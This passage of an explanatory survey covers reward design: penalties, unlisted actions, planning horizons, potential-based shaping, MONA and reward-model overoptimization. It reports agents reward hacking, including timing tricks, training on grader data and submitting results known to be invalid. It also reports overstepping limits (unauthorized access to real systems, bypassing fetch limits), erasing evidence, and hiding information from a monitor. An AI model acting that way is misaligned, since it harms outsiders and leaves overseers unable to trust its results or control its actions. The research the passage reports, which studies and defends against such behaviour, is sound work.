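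The post asks whether an AI could learn the general idea behind a set of patches. Given enough examples, it might infer unwritten restrictions, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. The post also warns that the AI might learn to manipulate the person supplying the examples. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about learning from examples. "Poisonous" is a simple idea to a person, but the set of molecules it covers has an extremely complicated boundary, and he thinks the same is true of "low-value".

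The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted most of this in a reply to the entry, but he took it as a reason to avoid designs that maximize an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions. He doubted that anyone would build advanced systems that way. Yudkowsky answered that capable agents would probably end up maximizing something over a rich set of options whatever their designers intended. The two disagree mostly about which systems people will build. Some current training does have the form that Christiano considered hopeless, such as the flat penalty that Khalifa and colleagues put on cheating. That penalty worked, but in an environment where the researchers could compute the true reward and so catch any new way of cheating.

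### A reward that a reset button broke

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested what happens to a reward chosen by automatic search when the agent gains an option that was absent during the search. The reward is a bonus that helps the agent learn, whereas the worked example uses a penalty, but both depend on which actions the designer allowed for.

Each agent was a policy trained for about two million steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The tasks came from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The search used two of them, DoorKey-8x8 and UnlockPickup, which both require the agent to pick up a key and open a door. Metoyer left a third task out of the search to test whether the chosen reward also worked there. That task, KeyCorridorS3R2, has several closed doors.

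The tasks are hard to learn from the task reward alone. Agents trained that way solved DoorKey-8x8 in 8 of 20 runs and the other two tasks in none. Metoyer therefore added a bonus modeled on needs such as hunger. The agent has four needs, for seeing new views, picking things up, dropping things, and opening or closing doors and boxes. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. The matching event lowers the need, and over time the need may rise again. If h is the level of a need and w its weight, the total drive is

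V = the sum of w·h² over the four needs

and the bonus at each step is the amount by which V falls. Each need has a weight, a measure of how much an event relieves it, and a refill rate, so a candidate reward consists of twelve numbers. When all four weights are positive, the bonuses in one attempt at a task cannot add up to more than the starting value of V.

Two search methods each proposed 120 candidates. One drew them at random, while the other, an algorithm called CMA-ES, concentrated its later proposals around its earlier successes. Metoyer trained agents on each candidate six times, three times on each search task, and scored it by the average success rate over all of training, which is 1 if an agent succeeds from the start and 0 if it never does. Metoyer then gave each method's three best candidates twenty new runs each and selected the best of the three for that method. The search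 took 1,560 training runs.

On the task that the search had not used, the CMA-ES reward scored 0.457, compared with 0.298 for the reward from the random search, 0.064 for a simpler novelty bonus and 0.004 for the task reward alone. A hand-designed reward that specified which key and door mattered scored higher, at 0.768.

Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey-8x8 with the CMA-ES reward and an action that reset their needs. MiniGrid's "done" action normally does nothing in this task, but here it set all four needs to zero and gave the agent a single reward equal to the whole remaining drive. With the reset, the average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20.

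Metoyer posted the plan for these tests in a public repository on October 28, 2026, before any search run began. The plan included the prediction about the reset. All the weights of the chosen reward were positive, so pressing reset at the first step would give a reward of 0.64, and a positive value meant that learning should collapse. The registered test confirmed this. The three comparisons on the unused task were also registered, and all came out as predicted. On the search tasks, four of the six registered comparisons came out as predicted, and the other two wrongly predicted that the CMA-ES reward would beat the random-search reward.

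Other findings are weaker evidence because the plan set no test for them. Agents with the reset scored below agents trained on the task reward alone, 0.136 against 0.286, but the two groups used different random seeds and Metoyer registered no comparison between them. A preset label for agents that behave as though hooked on the reset did apply, but one of its two criteria turned out to be too easy to meet. Late in training, agents pressed reset about 46 to 48 times per attempt, far above the threshold of one, but this was only 7.9% of their steps. Choosing randomly among the seven actions would give 14.3%.

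The collapse does not follow from the best-response argument. Agents with the reset collected an average bonus of 0.637 per attempt, almost the maximum, but agents without it already collected 0.592. The reset therefore added 0.045 to the bonus while eliminating most of the agents' successes. An agent that pressed it once and then solved the task would have earned nearly the full bonus plus the task reward, so a perfect maximizer would have kept solving the task. The formula may explain why the trained agents did not. Under this reward, the needs for picking up, dropping and opening things never refill. Once a reset has emptied them, picking up the key and opening the door earn no bonus, so the agent loses the signals that guided it to the solution. The trained policies stayed close to random, which fits this explanation, though the experiment did not test it.

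An extra action can therefore ruin a design by giving the agent more reward than honest work, as shortcut B does, or by disrupting learning even though honest work remains the best plan. Metoyer tested one reward, one task and one learning algorithm, with a reset that carried no penalty, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other settings. An earlier experiment of his had a similar result with a hand-designed reward and a small reset penalty. He recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments where designers select rewards, which deals with the reset button but not with exploits that nobody foresaw.

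### Unlisted routes in language-model agents

A language model that works as an agent can write and run programs, so nobody can list all its possible actions in advance. Evaluators often learn of an action only after the model has used it to get a high score.

*Reward Hacking*, a web page about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two such cases from the company's tests of AI research skills. In one, Claude had to speed up the training of a language model. It moved the heavy computation outside the timed section, so the measured part finished almost at once. In the other, Claude had to build a forecasting model, and it found the data the grader used for scoring and trained on it. No earlier model had used either method.

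Even researchers who study cheating have incomplete lists of exploits. *BenchShield* (2026) sorted the exploits in 456 recorded agent runs into categories prepared in advance, and one recurring exploit fit none of them. The grading program opened the agent's submission in a way that let the agent run its own code during grading. The agents did legitimate work before they exploited anything, so inspecting the environment at the start or the answer at the end would have missed the exploit.

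Different models cheat in different ways on the same task. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of agents running experiments to raise a model's test score. Two models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, accounted for 24 of the 36 instances of cheating. In 22 of those, the agent looked at which test questions the model had failed and wrote training examples to cover them. OpenAI's GPT models rarely cheated, and when they did, they mostly reran the same recipe with different random seeds and kept the best score. A penalty aimed only at the most common method would not have covered the one the GPT models mostly used.

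Designers may also leave an action off the list because they believe it is impossible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The evaluators had not prepared for harm to outsiders because they thought the models could not reach them.

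Telling an agent not to cheat does not reliably stop it from exploiting loopholes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an Anthropic agent in one of the tests exploited a loophole after being told not to cheat or use workarounds. An OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and then inserted code to erase the evidence.

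*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks, ran seven leading agents on them, and judged that 57.1% of the runs involved reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the figure by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results that they had recognized as invalid. This complicates Yudkowsky's argument about words like "poisonous", which assumes that the hard part is conveying to the system which actions are bad.

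Each of these cases shows that an unlisted route existed and that an agent took it once, but not how often agents find such routes in ordinary work. Measuring that requires a known number of runs, and even then the share depends heavily on the task. *Open-Endedness Bench* flagged most runs on a test of calling software functions and none on a set of competition mathematics problems. *BenchShield* found reward hacking in 314 of its 456 runs, or 69%, but that rate applies only to those runs on those benchmarks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with consequences for real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately turned internet access on, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic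 puts on its general-release models, so the result is weak evidence about how often the public versions would do the same.

Planted shortcuts measure how willing an agent is to take a route that the researchers already know. BAITBENCH presents its result as a lower bound on that willingness. Planted shortcuts cannot measure how often an agent finds a route that nobody planned.

The count also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its security tests and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts of tests with internet access, which the first search had missed and which turned up in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in that scan, and found no further incidents as serious. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) points out that much of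 the research on reward hacking relies on this kind of review, in which a language model reads an agent's reasoning after the run. A reviewer may miss the routes that are hardest to recognize, which need the largest penalties because they are detected least often.

### Penalizing everything that is not allowed

The designer could instead penalize everything except a set of approved actions. Yudkowsky recommends something close to this, with an AI working within a conservative set of approved strategies instead of all conceivable strategies minus the forbidden ones. In the worked example, shortcut B would then trigger the detector as often as shortcut A does, and a penalty of 5 would work again.

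The approved list also leaves out honest methods that nobody thought of. Suppose the detector fires on 90% of all unlisted work, honest or not, and on 10% of listed honest work. If the agent cannot tell in advance whether a job will need an unlisted method, the chance of a false alarm on honest work rises with the share of jobs that need one. If one job in ten does, the average false alarm rate is 18%, and honest work is a best response only at a penalty of about 5.56. If the share is larger, honest work is not a best response at any penalty.

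An agent that can tell which jobs need an unlisted method will decline them. At p = 6 it gets 9.4 for honest work by a listed method, 9 for doing nothing, 8.6 for a shortcut and 4.6 for honest work by an unlisted method. If three jobs in ten need an unlisted method, the designer's average payoff is about 6.6. That is below the 9.5 at the original optimum but far better than losing 20 to shortcut B. The approved list makes most sense where honest work is routine and an unknown shortcut could do great harm, and least sense in research or programming, where designers use an agent partly because it may find methods they had not considered.

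Approved actions can also have unapproved uses. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on what its web-fetching tool could fetch. Every step used the approved tool. The report's three other kinds of cases included submitting a sensitive form on a real website and reaching data behind a fee. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. In Metoyer's experiment, the "done" action was part of the environment all along, so a list of allowed actions would have included it without recording that its effect had changed. In the environment that Khalifa and colleagues built, the model also had permission to edit both files, including the one with the test.

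To rule out such cases, the designer has to approve specific uses of each tool, with specific effects. Yudkowsky's proposal goes this far, since it covers strategies and ways of achieving a goal as well as individual actions. But describing every acceptable use of a web browser is about as hard as describing every unacceptable one, so the designer again has to cover a wide range of uses with a finite list.

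Designers can also remove an action instead of penalizing it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for all internal evaluations after the incidents with its fetch tool and the web forms. Removal needs no detector and causes no false alarms, but Anthropic can no longer use those tests to see how Claude behaves on live websites. Removal also works only if the action is really gone, and the security tests with the misconfigured connection show that designers can be wrong about that.

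The designer can also let the agent ask for approval. In Yudkowsky's story, an AI that kept honestly checking new plans with its users might avoid the worst outcome, though he would not want to rely on this. In the worked example, a request for approval could replace the penalty on unlisted honest methods, so the agent would no longer decline those jobs. Someone would then have to review the requests, and the agent would have to recognize which of its plans are new. Claude's use of link shorteners, for example, could have passed as ordinary fetching. Economists have studied paying for results instead of listing the agent's actions.

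## Agents that plan further ahead than assumed

A designer who has listed every action can still misjudge how much the consequences matter to the agent. Many consequences arrive long after the action, and how much they matter to the agent depends on how far ahead it plans.

Researchers describe the horizon in two main ways. The discount factor γ from the first section gives later rewards gradually less weight. With a search depth d, the agent adds up all the rewards it expects within the next d steps and ignores the rest, as a chess program does when it examines only a few moves ahead.

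### One penalty, several horizons

Suppose a violation gives the agent a reward of 100, but only after 50 steps, and the designer imposes an immediate penalty of 5.

| Agent's horizon | What the delayed 100 is worth at the start | Does an immediate penalty of 5 deter the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.52 | Yes |
| γ = 0.95 | 7.7 | No |
| γ = 0.99 | 60.5 | No |
| Search depth 49 | 0 | Yes |
| Search depth 50 | 100 | No |

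At the assumed discount factor of γ = 0.9, the penalty is almost ten times as large as it needs to be, but that margin disappears once γ reaches about 0.942. The penalty therefore deters an agent for which rewards lose half their value every 7 steps, but not one for which they lose half every 12 steps. If the agent instead plans to a fixed search depth, the change is abrupt, and a single extra step of lookahead raises the value of the violation from 0 to 100.

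An immediate penalty of more than 100 would work at any horizon. But false alarms limit how large a penalty can usefully be, so the designer cannot simply assume the longest possible horizon.

The opposite error occurs when the penalty arrives late. In the worked example, suppose the agent gets its proxy reward at once but the detector's penalty comes ten steps later. An agent with γ = 0.9 discounts the penalty to 35% of its size. At p = 5, it values the shortcut at 12.4 and honest work at 9.8, so it takes the shortcut. An agent that searches fewer than ten steps ahead ignores the penalty, however large it is.

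Raising the penalty helps only if the designer knows the agent's planning horizon. The agent with γ = 0.9 works honestly only if the delayed penalty is between 14.3 and 28.7. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the range is 5.5 to 11.1. These ranges don't overlap, so no single penalty works for both. A penalty of 15 gets honest work from the short-sighted agent, but the far-sighted one does nothing because it barely discounts the penalties for false alarms. With these numbers, one penalty can work for both agents only if the delay is seven steps or less.

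People are harder still to describe with one number. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016), Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan study agents that multiply any cost in the present step by a factor b and count later costs at face value. A "sophisticated" agent knows it will have the same bias in later steps and plans around it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that such an agent may complete a task for one reward and refuse it for a larger one.

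Suppose b = 2, so an hour of work feels like two on the day the agent does it. A task takes 6 hours of preparation on Monday, and the agent can then finish it with 6 hours of work on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday. If the reward is worth 19 hours of work, the agent knows it would give up on Wednesday, when the 10 hours would feel like 20, so it would finish on Tuesday. On Monday the whole task feels like 12 + 6 = 18 hours, so the agent starts. If the reward is worth 21 hours, the agent knows it would be willing to work on Wednesday and would therefore put the work off on Tuesday. On Monday the task then feels like 12 + 10 = 22 hours, so the agent refuses. A "naive" agent, which does not foresee its own delay, would start for a reward of 21 hours and finish on Wednesday.

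### Rewards tuned to a short horizon

A designer who knows that the agent has a short horizon can choose a reward to suit it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues present this idea in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* as an "optimal reward" framework, with evolution as the designer. The designer again solves a two-level problem, and the reward function that leads the agent to earn the most true reward may differ from the true reward. Here the designer deliberately creates the gap between proxy and true reward that caused the trouble in earlier examples.

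Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea on a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid whose three rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The designer's objective is the number of worms the bird eats. The bird can be up to 8 steps from its next reward, so if it plans fewer than 8 steps ahead, every action often looks equally good and it moves at random.

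Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently. The bonus is proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same state. For each search depth from 0 to 9, they looked for the mix of worm reward and bonus that led the bird to eat the most worms, and measured the result over 200,000 steps in each of 200 trials.

The tuned reward did at least as well as the worm reward alone at every depth. At intermediate depths it did much better, because the bonus made the bird explore the corridors systematically. In some cases it helped as much as two extra steps of search. At depth 0 the bird does not plan, so no reward makes a difference. At depth 8 and above the worm reward alone was already optimal.

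Other limits gave similar results. In one experiment, the bird could plan without limit but saw a worm only when standing on it. With the worm reward alone it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, while a bird moving at random ate 0.006. The tuned reward raised this to 0.0745, and a bird that kept track of where it had already looked reached 0.1153. In another experiment, the bird could not tell two squares in a dark room apart, and tuning raised the rate from 0.0138 to 0.0895, close to the optimum of 0.0903.

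Sorg and colleagues tuned the reward separately for each planning depth, so their experiment does not measure what happens when the bird plans further than the designer assumed. But their results imply that a tuned reward cannot help a bird that searches 8 steps or more, and the bonus could well harm it. In the experiment with hidden worms, the best mix put a weight of 0.147 on eating a worm and 0.989 on the bonus. With those weights, an action last taken ten steps ago earns 0.40 more than one taken two steps ago, which is more than the reward for two worms. A bird that could see the worms and plan fully would give up some worms to collect bonuses.

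A tuned reward does not always depend on the agent's limits. In Acrobot, a standard task in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line, Sorg and colleagues varied how finely the learning agent could distinguish positions and found roughly the same best reward at every setting. The group's next paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), presents a method that adjusts the reward from the agent's experience while it acts, so the reward could in principle adapt if the agent changes.

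Some designers favour a short horizon from the start. In their joint search, Gupta and colleagues subtract a multiple of the discount factor from the score, which raises the ranking of rewards that lead to good behaviour in an agent that barely looks ahead.

Such a reward can fail even in a simple task. A robot gets 10 for reaching a goal, which ends the task, 1 for every step towards it, and nothing for a step away. A robot that looks one step ahead always moves forward and arrives, as does one with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. But a robot with γ = 0.99 does better by walking to one step from the goal and then stepping back and forth forever. From there, this earns a discounted total of about 50, compared with 11 for taking the last step. The reward fails once γ exceeds about 0.956.

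### Shaping rewards that cancel

The robot can exploit the bonus because it gains 1 for stepping forward and loses nothing for stepping back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

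F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over three steps, with each reward discounted in the usual way, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. The first is the same whatever the agent does. The last is zero if the task ends in a state with potential zero, and shrinks towards zero if the task goes on forever. Every plan therefore gains the same total, so the best plan stays the best. If the robot's potential is minus its distance to the goal, walking back and forth forever earns as much extra reward as going straight to it.

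Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a bad plan optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. A penalty of the theorem's form cannot deter a fully far-sighted agent from anything, because it adds back later whatever reward it subtracts now. To change such an agent's best plan, the designer needs a penalty that does not cancel, and so has to get its size right.

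The guarantee also requires the agent to maximize the whole discounted sum, with the same γ as in the formula. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that if the agent stops counting after H steps, the term γ^H Φ(s_H) remains in the sum. The last state depends on what the agent does, so the agent is maximizing something different from the original reward. An agent that looks one step ahead weighs its immediate reward against the potential of the next state. If the potentials measure the true long-term value of each state, this agent behaves as well as one that plans to the end. Otherwise, the potentials can mislead it.

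*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes an agent that must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent's extra reward comes from a potential equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the largest distance. The potential is zero wherever the task ends, including in the lava. Halfway to the goal, a good step forward earns an extra reward of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5, so an agent that maximized only the next extra reward would step into the lava. Over a whole attempt that starts at the largest distance, the extra rewards total 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task reward distinguishes the two outcomes.

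An agent that plans further ahead than the formula assumes can be rewarded for staying away from the goal. If the designer sets γ = 0.99 and the agent does not discount at all, each state it passes through adds a leftover reward of −0.01 times that state's potential. When the potential is minus the distance to the goal, this leftover is small but positive. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* considers attempts of up to 324 steps. If the scaled distance never exceeds 1, the leftover rewards can add up to 3.24, while the terms that cancel as intended add up to at most 1.

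Even when the horizons match, the theorem covers only the best plan, not how quickly the agent learns it. Gupta and colleagues prove that in policy gradients, a common family of learning methods, potential-based rewards leave the average update unchanged and can make the updates noisier. The classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews twelve families of methods, many of which revise the reward during training, and concludes that how the speed of revision relates to the stability of learning remains unresolved.

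### Committing against an opponent that looks a few moves ahead

In a game, an opponent can exploit a player's short planning horizon. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, study games in which a leader commits to a strategy for every situation that could arise, and a follower looks only k moves ahead. The follower uses a rule of thumb called an evaluation function to estimate how good each position k moves ahead is, then picks the move that leads to the best estimate.

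The leader can benefit in two ways. Its commitments beyond the follower's planning limit don't affect the follower's choice, so it can play whatever is best for itself there. Before the limit, it can steer the follower towards positions that the follower overrates.

Earlier work assumed that the leader knows the evaluation function exactly. Kroer and colleagues assume only that each value lies within a known interval. Any of several moves may then be the follower's best, depending on the true values, and the leader plans for whichever of them is worst for the leader. The resulting optimization problem is of the same order of size as the one without uncertainty.

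They tested this on two small poker games. Kuhn poker has three cards and one round of betting. The other game has four cards, two kings and two jacks, and two rounds of betting. The follower's evaluation function was the value of each position under perfect play plus random noise. The table shows the leader's average winnings when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Game | Follower's lookahead | Interval 0.01 | Interval 0.1 | Interval 0.5 | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
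|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round poker | 1 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Two-round poker | 2 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Kuhn poker | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

When the follower looked one more step ahead, the leader's winnings fell by half in the two-round game and to nothing in Kuhn poker. Widening the intervals from 0.01 to 0.1, which made the leader more cautious, barely reduced its winnings when the follower looked one step ahead, but eliminated nearly all of them in the two-round game when the follower looked two steps ahead.

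A separate experiment tested the intervals against errors in the intruder's payoffs, using a game where two patrols try to catch an intruder with full lookahead. A leader that assumed it knew the payoffs expected 0.842, but could get as little as 0.474 when they were off by up to 1. Intervals of width 2 secured 0.688 against errors of that size, but only 0.417 against errors of up to 2, which is worse than no protection. Intervals of width 4 secured 0.667 against every error the researchers tried.

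All of these intervals concern payoffs or evaluations. The leader always knows the follower's search depth, and Kroer and colleagues did not test a strategy built for one depth against a follower that searches to a different depth. In poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, so no commitment can earn more against an opponent that plans to the end than the value of the game under perfect play. A commitment designed to exploit a one-step planner can earn less than that value against such an opponent.

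### Limiting the horizon on purpose

A designer who trains the agent can choose its horizon instead of guessing it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this as a safety method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for the reward at that step, which has two parts:

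reward for action a = immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer must make without seeing the outcome. In the example at the start of this section, the reward of 100 that arrives after 50 steps would no longer reinforce the violation. A small penalty would then be enough, unless the overseer approved of the violation. Like the potentials for an agent that looks one step ahead, the approval gives the agent the foresight of whoever sets the numbers.

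MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer to win approval.

The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. An evaluator rewards tests for being correct but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests and code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model got lower rewards in training but wrote better code.

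In the second setting, the same kind of model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty but described applicants of some nationalities more negatively, which let it score higher than it could have without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without the information, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its accuracy. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information, so the penalty was not the reason for the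 hiding.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and then push in two boxes. The second box makes up for as many as 100 extra steps, so a far-sighted agent will block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's best behaviour at different horizons. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed in one box, and with long horizons it blocked the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without cheating at some intermediate horizon.

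The approval must not depend on outcomes. In the loan setting, the researchers based the approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten application. The model being trained soon learned to influence the copy by hiding nationality in the tone of the text, and the cheating returned.

MONA gives up some performance because an agent cannot learn a plan that works for reasons the overseer does not understand, even if the plan is excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. They therefore did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes did limited harm. They suggested it for future systems whose plans people cannot evaluate, and for cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.

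MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The designer has to make the steps small enough to judge one at a time. MONA limits what training reinforces, not how far ahead the model can reason. A model that acquired long-term goals in some other way could still pursue a plan over many steps, so a penalty that relies on a short horizon could fail. Both experiments with language models had only two steps, which is too few to test this.

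The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a known solution to the task, which a real overseer would not have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this perfect approval with simple models trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. In the original researchers' published data, a neural network trained with MONA and perfect approval also never cheated, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With ordinary training, the network cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time.

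Heath's runs were short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. An agent that fails at almost everything also has little opportunity to cheat. Heath therefore leaves open whether longer training with learned approval would recover the performance or bring the cheating back.

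## Stronger or differently built learners with the same actions

A penalty can fail even when the designer has listed every action and judged the planning horizon correctly. The agent still has to find out which action gives the highest reward, and agents differ in how, and how well, they do this. A designer who adjusts the penalty by watching one learner fits it to that learner.

Suppose honest work in the worked example is easy to learn, but shortcut A takes an exact sequence of steps that an agent exploring at random hits once in 1,000 tries. An agent that stops exploring after 10 tries finds the shortcut about 1% of the time. A designer who tests penalties on this agent does best with no penalty, because false alarms are then harmless. The average payoff is 9.70, compared with 9.5 at p = 5. An agent that explores for 1,000 tries finds the shortcut 63% of the time, and without a penalty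 the designer's average payoff falls to about −9.

A designer who computes a penalty from the full list of actions already assumes that the agent finds the best one, so a stronger learner cannot do better than the designer expected. A stronger learner can do better than expected when the designer cannot compute a best response and uses a trained agent as a stand-in, as is usual in reinforcement learning.

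### Larger networks and faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic test of how an agent's capability affects its behavior under a faulty reward. They built nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated environments, trained agents of different capability on each proxy, and scored them on the true reward. Each proxy gave the right goals the wrong weights, replaced a goal with a different measure of the same thing, or measured a goal in only part of the environment.

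| Environment | What was wrong with the proxy | Did true reward fall as the network grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Too little weight on health | No | |
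| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting | No | |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic cases, the agent controls some of the cars on a ramp that joins a highway, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks, which could accelerate and brake in the same way, learned to stop their cars on the ramp. The highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the people in the stopped cars never got to work, so the average commute became much longer.

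In the epidemic simulation, the agent tightened or loosened social distancing rules, and the proxy ignored how unpopular the rules were. Larger networks imposed strict rules earlier, before hospitals began to fill. This kept both infections and the average strictness of the rules low, but people would have faced heavy restrictions with no visible reason. In the insulin case, results worsened gradually as networks grew. Larger networks gave more insulin to reduce the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

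More capability did no harm in the other four cases. In one, the agent flew a plane in an Atari game. The proxy rewarded it for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better and survived longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints. The proxy described the goal poorly, but the best way to satisfy it also produced a good score.

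Pan and colleagues varied capability in three other ways. In the Atari game whose proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm with the same proxy. The count of five harmful cases out of nine therefore depends on how one measures capability. Finer control of the cars lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same, and more testing for the virus lowered the true reward slightly. These last two changes affect what the agent can do or see, so they are not clean tests of better learning.

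The designer would have had little warning. In most cases the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even among the actions of agents that had learned to exploit the proxy. In the four sudden cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size, so the trend on smaller networks would not have predicted it. But the researchers chose the faults in the proxies, so five out of nine does not measure how often ordinary rewards fail.

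### Pushing too hard on a reward model

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy is trained harder against a reward model. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to supply the true, or "gold", reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on the labels.

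They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, a number that is zero when the trained policy gives every answer the same probability as the original policy and grows as the two move apart. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed one of two curves. For best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the curve was

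R(d) = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(α − β·log d).

The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the policy is no better than before optimization. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 2.5 and returns to zero at 5. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its formula probably does not hold very close to d = 0, where the slope is infinite.

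Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 6. The formula then predicted their results for n up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10. A designer who knows α and β can therefore predict where the decline will begin. Larger proxy models and more training data both raised the gold reward, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

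Gao and colleagues found that a stronger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Their policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This seems to conflict with the traffic result, but Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting points, while Pan and colleagues let each network optimize without holding that distance fixed. Gao and colleagues also compared only two sizes, so they could have missed a sudden change at a larger size.

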